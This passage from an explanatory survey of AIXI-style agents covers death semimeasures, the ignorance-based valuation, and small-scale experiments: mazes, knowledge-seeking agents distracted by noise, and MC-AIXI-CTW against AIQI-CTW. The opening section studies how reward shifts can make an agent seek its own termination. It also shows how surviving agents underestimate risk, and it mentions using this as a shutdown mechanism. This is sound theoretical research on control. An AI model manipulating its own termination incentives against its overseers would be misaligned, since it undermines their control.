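### When the percepts stop

The semimeasures in AIXI's mixture can leave some probability unassigned. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no further percept cannot act again. They prove that replacing this chance of death with an equal chance of entering a state where the reward is always 0 leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

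Death is therefore the worst outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But if we subtract 1 from every reward in the cliff example and let a jump end the percepts, staying gives a reward of −1/2 at every step while death still counts as 0, so an agent that knows the environment will jump. Martin and colleagues show that this happens whenever all rewards are negative and an action leads to certain death. With ordinary probabilities, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the agent's choices. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect to make an agent shut itself down before it becomes dangerous, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose risks of its own.

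An agent that survives also underestimates danger. Suppose it starts out giving equal weight to two explanations, one in which each step carries a 1% risk of death and an otherwise identical one with no risk. After it survives 459 steps, the risky explanation has only about 1% of the weight, so the agent estimates the risk per step at about 0.01%, even if it is really 1%. Only the agent's death would count in favor of the risky explanation, and the agent can never observe that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of this risk tends to 0 for the actions it takes. But if AIXI has always avoided a cliff, it may still believe that jumping would be fatal.

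In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to correspond to death. It may only mean that some programs in the mixture have stopped making predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures. It rates each policy by its lowest expected utility over this set, calculated with the Choquet integral.

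If no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst possible future gives a reward of 0 forever, so each policy has the same value under both readings. The values differ when the lowest possible reward is not 0. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 2 and otherwise ends the percepts. The discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

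| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the percepts end, an agent that interprets this as death expects no further reward. An agent that interprets it as ignorance assumes the lowest possible reward, which is 1 per step, so it prefers action 2. The ignorance interpretation also removes the odd effect of negative rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the worst possible future too, so all policies lose the same value and the agent still avoids the cliff.

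Wyeth and Hutter's approach also works for goals other than reward, as long as utility is a continuous function of the history. If a program can approximate the utilities from below, it can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative. The improvement doesn't directly make AIXI easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst, and suggest that a well-justified way of normalising the probabilities might be a better solution.

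## What do experiments with small versions show?

AIXI's formula sums over every program and searches every possible future up to the horizon. An agent that runs on a real computer has to replace both parts, usually with a small class of models and a random sample of those futures.

Even a small maze has too many possible layouts to store a weight for each. If each tile of a 10 × 10 grid can be either empty or a wall, there are 2¹⁰⁰ layouts. With five actions, 16 observations and three rewards, a full search only six steps ahead would have to cover 240⁶, or about 2 · 10¹⁴, sequences of events. The agents in the experiments below typically used 100 models and simulated 600 futures per action. Their planner, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, simulates futures one at a time and concentrates on actions that have done well so far. It also updates the weights of the models within each simulation,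 so it can account for the value of gaining information.

Experiments with small versions of these agents can show whether the mechanisms behind the theorems matter within a few hundred steps. When an agent does badly, though, the cause may be its planner rather than one of these mechanisms. The experiments can't confirm or refute a theorem about behavior in the limit or about all computable environments.

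### Looking for a reward in a maze

John Aslanides ran what appear to be the first experiments comparing these agents, for the master's thesis *AIXIjs*. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter reported many of them again in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

The agent starts in the top left corner of a 10 × 10 maze and sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for hitting a wall. One tile is a dispenser, which looks like an empty tile but gives 100 points with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on it. The best policy is to walk to the dispenser and stay there, for an average of 75 points a step.

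Most experiments consisted of 50 runs of 200 steps, with equal initial weights, γ = 0.99 and a planning horizon of six steps. Those six steps account for only about 6% of the total discount weight, so the agents looked much less far ahead than their discount factor implies.

There were two model classes:

- The location class contains 100 models, one for each possible position of the dispenser. The agent knows the rest of the maze. A single payout reveals the position.
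- The tile-by-tile class treats each tile separately. The agent doesn't know the layout, the number of dispensers or how often they pay.

With the location class, the Bayes-optimal agent's results varied widely, as it found the dispenser early in some runs and not at all in others. An agent that knew the dispenser's position from the start did far better but still fell short of the optimum, because the planner wasted simulations on plans such as repeatedly moving left and right.

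Thompson sampling did much worse than the Bayes-optimal agent. In 50 runs, it never found the dispenser before step 50. It picks a location according to its current weights, goes there and waits until the horizon ends, although four steps without a payout are enough to rule out a tile with more than 99% confidence. With a horizon of six, it can pick only 33 locations in 200 steps. A shorter horizon would waste less time on each tile, but the planner can't find a dispenser beyond its horizon.

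Thompson sampling plans with one model instead of 100, so it needs far less computation. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of 10, the gap between them narrowed. The theorem that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean concerns the limit, so these results don't contradict it, but they show how poorly an agent can do at first when it tests one guess at a time.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action directly, did worse still. It acted at random 5% of the time, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. Aslanides concludes that random exploration is ineffective in this maze. But Q-learning also treated places with the same surrounding walls as identical, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

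Both works describe BayesExp, but neither reports scores for it.

### How the prior and the planner changed the results

Aslanides gave the agent a dogmatic prior, which put a high weight on models with traps next to the starting corner. The agent would lose 5 points a step forever in a trap but only 1 point a step by waiting, so it never moved. The maze had no traps, and the agent would lose 200 points over 200 steps by staying still.

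A preference for simple models could help or hurt. The minimum description length (MDL) agent acts as if the simplest model it hasn't ruled out were true. Here, "simplest" meant first in a list of tiles that began at the starting corner. When the dispenser gave a reward every time, one step on a tile without a reward ruled that tile out. The MDL agent searched the tiles in order and beat the Bayes-optimal agent, which often went deeper into the maze before it had fully searched the beginning. The MDL agent's preference helped because the dispenser happened to be near the start of the list.

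When the dispenser gave a reward only 75% of the time, the MDL agent stayed on the first tile for the whole run. The probability that a working dispenser gives no reward for t steps is 0.25ᵗ, which is tiny after 200 steps but never zero.

The Bayes-optimal agent, by contrast, did worse without noise. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, it ruled out tiles so quickly that few candidates remained, which made it hard to plan with a short horizon.

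It is less clear which model class leads to more reward. The Bayes-optimal agent explored more with the tile-by-tile class, since it learned nothing about the other tiles from finding one dispenser. It sometimes left the dispenser to look for another. *AIXIjs* reports that the agent earned considerably less with this class than with the location class because it knew less at the start. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which used the same default settings, reports that the agent performed significantly better with the tile-by-tile class because it was less likely to get stuck.

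With either class, the agent had largely stopped exploring by about step 150. In one run, it explored much of a 20 × 20 maze but settled for a poor dispenser without finding a better one. This resembles Orseau's "good enough effect", though one run with a short-sighted planner is weak evidence for a theorem about perfect planning.

Aslanides also varied the planner's settings, using an agent that already knew its environment. The agent needed about 400 simulations per action to do well in the maze, and one that also has to learn its environment would need more. A longer planning horizon made little difference, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon while the number of simulations stayed the same.

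The horizon mattered more in a task that rewards patience. One action gives 4 points immediately. The other gives 1,000 points, but only after the agent takes it six times in a row, which averages about 167 points a step. The agent could find the patient policy only with a horizon of at least six steps. Its success also depended on a parameter that controls how much the planner varies its simulated plans. Values from 0.05 to 0.5 led to optimal play, 0.01 made the agent miss the large reward, and values of 1 or more made it unreliable.

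### Why noise can hold an agent's attention

Noise is a bigger problem for agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Orseau introduced such agents in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as an alternative to AIXI that doesn't need a teacher to define its rewards.

An entropy-seeking agent values percepts that it considers unlikely. If ξ is the probability its mixture gave to what happened, its reward is −log ξ in the "Shannon" version and −ξ in the "Square" version. This reward makes sense in a deterministic environment, where the agent can be unsure of the next percept only if it is unsure which environment it is in.

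In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) studied an information-seeking agent that does not treat noise as information. Its reward is information gain, which BayesExp also pursues in its bursts of exploration. Here, information gain is measured as the fall in the entropy of the agent's weights.

For the Shannon version, the two goals differ by exactly the amount of noise that the agent expects:

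expected surprise = expected information gain + average entropy of the models' own predictions

For example, suppose one tile shows a coin flip at every step. The agent considers it equally likely that the coin is fair and that it always lands heads. There is also a 1/16 chance that a dispenser is behind a closed door, and the agent could find out by looking once.

| Option | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
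|---|---|---|
| First look at the coin | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Another look at the coin after tails has appeared | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Look behind the door | 0.34 bits | 0.34 bits |

If both agents plan one step ahead, the entropy-seeking agent starts with the coin. Once it sees tails, it knows that the coin is fair, but even a perfect prediction of 1/2 leaves one bit of surprise per flip, so it never opens the door. The information-seeking agent opens the door first, then watches the coin until tails appears, after which it has nothing more to learn from the coin.

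Aslanides tested this by placing a noisy tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile showed random percepts drawn from a set so large that each was less likely than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. Both entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring to watch the tile, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze normally.

In the ordinary maze, the dispenser was the only source of noise. After 200 steps, the agents had visited the following shares of the reachable tiles, given as the mean and standard deviation over 50 runs:

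| Agent | Location class | Tile-by-tile class |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking, Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

With the location class, the agents had nothing left to learn after one payout. The entropy-seeking agents then stayed on the dispenser because its payouts remained unpredictable. The information-seeking agent had no reason to prefer any action, so it wandered at random and visited a few more tiles by chance. Its lead of 11 percentage points is only a little more than twice the standard error.

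The tile-by-tile class gives clearer evidence, because the agents still had something to learn after they found the dispenser. The information-seeking agent had explored more than 90% of the maze after 100 steps. The Shannon agent did worst, probably because the planner must be given the highest possible reward and −log ξ has no maximum. Aslanides suggests that this made the agent seek less and less likely percepts.

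The dispenser's "noise" came from a computer's pseudorandom generator. None of the agents' models included the generator, so the agents could only treat its output as random. AIXI's model class does include it, so an entropy-seeking agent with that class and unlimited computation could eventually predict the payouts and lose interest in them.

In one result that remains unexplained, both entropy-seeking agents earned more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent when using the location class. The dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, so they had an incentive to stay on it. But with exact planning, no agent should have a higher expected reward than the Bayes-optimal one under the same prior. Aslanides gave the Bayes-optimal agent 2,000 simulations per action instead of 600 and got a similar result. A programming error seemed unlikely because the agents differed in only one line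 of code, but Aslanides couldn't rule it out. The result doesn't refute the theory, because an agent that plans six steps ahead is not truly Bayes-optimal, but it is a reason to be cautious about the other reward comparisons.

The information-seeking agent also has theoretical advantages. Leike and Hutter report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal for their own goals in deterministic computable environments. But the information-seeking agent learns what would have happened if it had acted differently, which AIXI may not learn. Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

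The information-seeking agent's main drawback is how much computation it needs. With the location class and 600 simulations, the worst-case formulas in *AIXIjs* give about 18,000 operations per action for Thompson sampling, 1.8 million for the Bayes-optimal agent and 180 million for the information-seeking agent, leaving out constant factors. Methods for larger problems approximate the agent's uncertainty, for example with neural networks that represent a range of possible models. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) says these methods need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to visual tasks such as Atari games or robotics.

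### An AIXI approximation that learned to play games

The first practical approximation of AIXI, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, predates the maze experiments. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes this agent, which combines Monte Carlo tree search with context tree weighting. Context tree weighting uses a mixture of models to predict each bit from the bits just before it. Each model is a tree that specifies which recent bits matter and how likely a 1 is in each case. Smaller trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI. Context tree weighting can update the whole mixture in time proportional to the depth of the trees.

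Because it planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, it could recognize the value of exploring only if the benefit came within those steps. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random with a probability that declined over time. In rock-paper-scissors, this probability was

0.999 · 0.99999ᵗ

at step t, which is 90% at step 10,000 and 37% at step 100,000. They then turned random exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. Since the designers supplied the exploration, the results don't show whether AIXI itself would explore enough.

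The opponent in rock-paper-scissors played at random, except that it always repeated rock after winning with it. The agent received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper once. Scissors earns 0 on average against random play and loses to rock one time in three, so the agent can play its winning paper in a quarter of all rounds, for an average reward of 0.25. An agent that played paper against the repeated rock but otherwise played at random would average only 0.10.

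MC-AIXI-CTW reached an average reward of 0.25 after 10,000 rounds, using 5,000 simulations and about 2.5 seconds of search per action. With a simpler planner that tried each possible first action and then chose the later actions at random, it averaged 0.20.

The choice of planner made a larger difference in a game with a tiger behind one door and gold behind another. The agent had to listen for the tiger while seated, then stand up, then open a door. Its average reward was 3.97 with tree search and −0.97 with the simpler planner. In the other six small tasks, the two planners performed about equally well.

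The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states. The agent didn't know the layout of the maze. It saw only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and could smell food a few tiles away. Its trees were 96 bits deep, which covered less than four steps of experience, and it planned four steps ahead.

The agent's play improved over 250,000 steps and with more simulations per action. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. The best possible score is unknown, so the experiment doesn't show how close the agent came to optimal play.

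Veness and colleagues expect the agent to do poorly wherever recent bits don't predict the next one well, and they think it can't handle real images or audio. It would also fail to predict secure pseudorandom data, because it uses context tree weighting, an efficient algorithm, and no efficient algorithm can predict such data much better than chance.

### AIQI against MC-AIXI-CTW

Kim and Lee used context tree weighting to build a computable version of AIQI. Like AIQI itself, their agent AIQI-CTW does no planning, so it needs no tree search. In 2026 they compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the tasks from 2011, with eight runs each:

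- Biased rock-paper-scissors.
- Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards.
- A 4 × 4 grid in which the agent receives a reward for reaching one corner, but its observations reveal nothing about its position.

AIQI-CTW chose its actions much faster than MC-AIXI-CTW and performed better on all three tasks under the limited computing budget. Kim and Lee plot the rewards over time. They point out that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

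The table compares the resources MC-AIXI-CTW needed for near-optimal play in 2011 with those it had in the new experiments:

| Task | Simulations per action, 2011 | Simulations per action, 2026 | Steps of experience, 2011 | Total steps, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 5,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 250 | 200 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 500 | 40 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

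AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps in each task. The comparison therefore supports the claim that AIQI-CTW learns more per second of computing time in these games, but not the claim that it plays better when both agents have ample resources.

The experiments also don't test AIQI's optimality theorem. AIQI-CTW predicted 2 to 12 steps ahead with 9 or 13 reward levels, and used 2 to 12 mixtures, far fewer than in the earlier example that meets the theorem's conditions. Its actions were almost entirely random at first, and its exploration rate took about 46,000 steps to fall to the permanent minimum of 1%.
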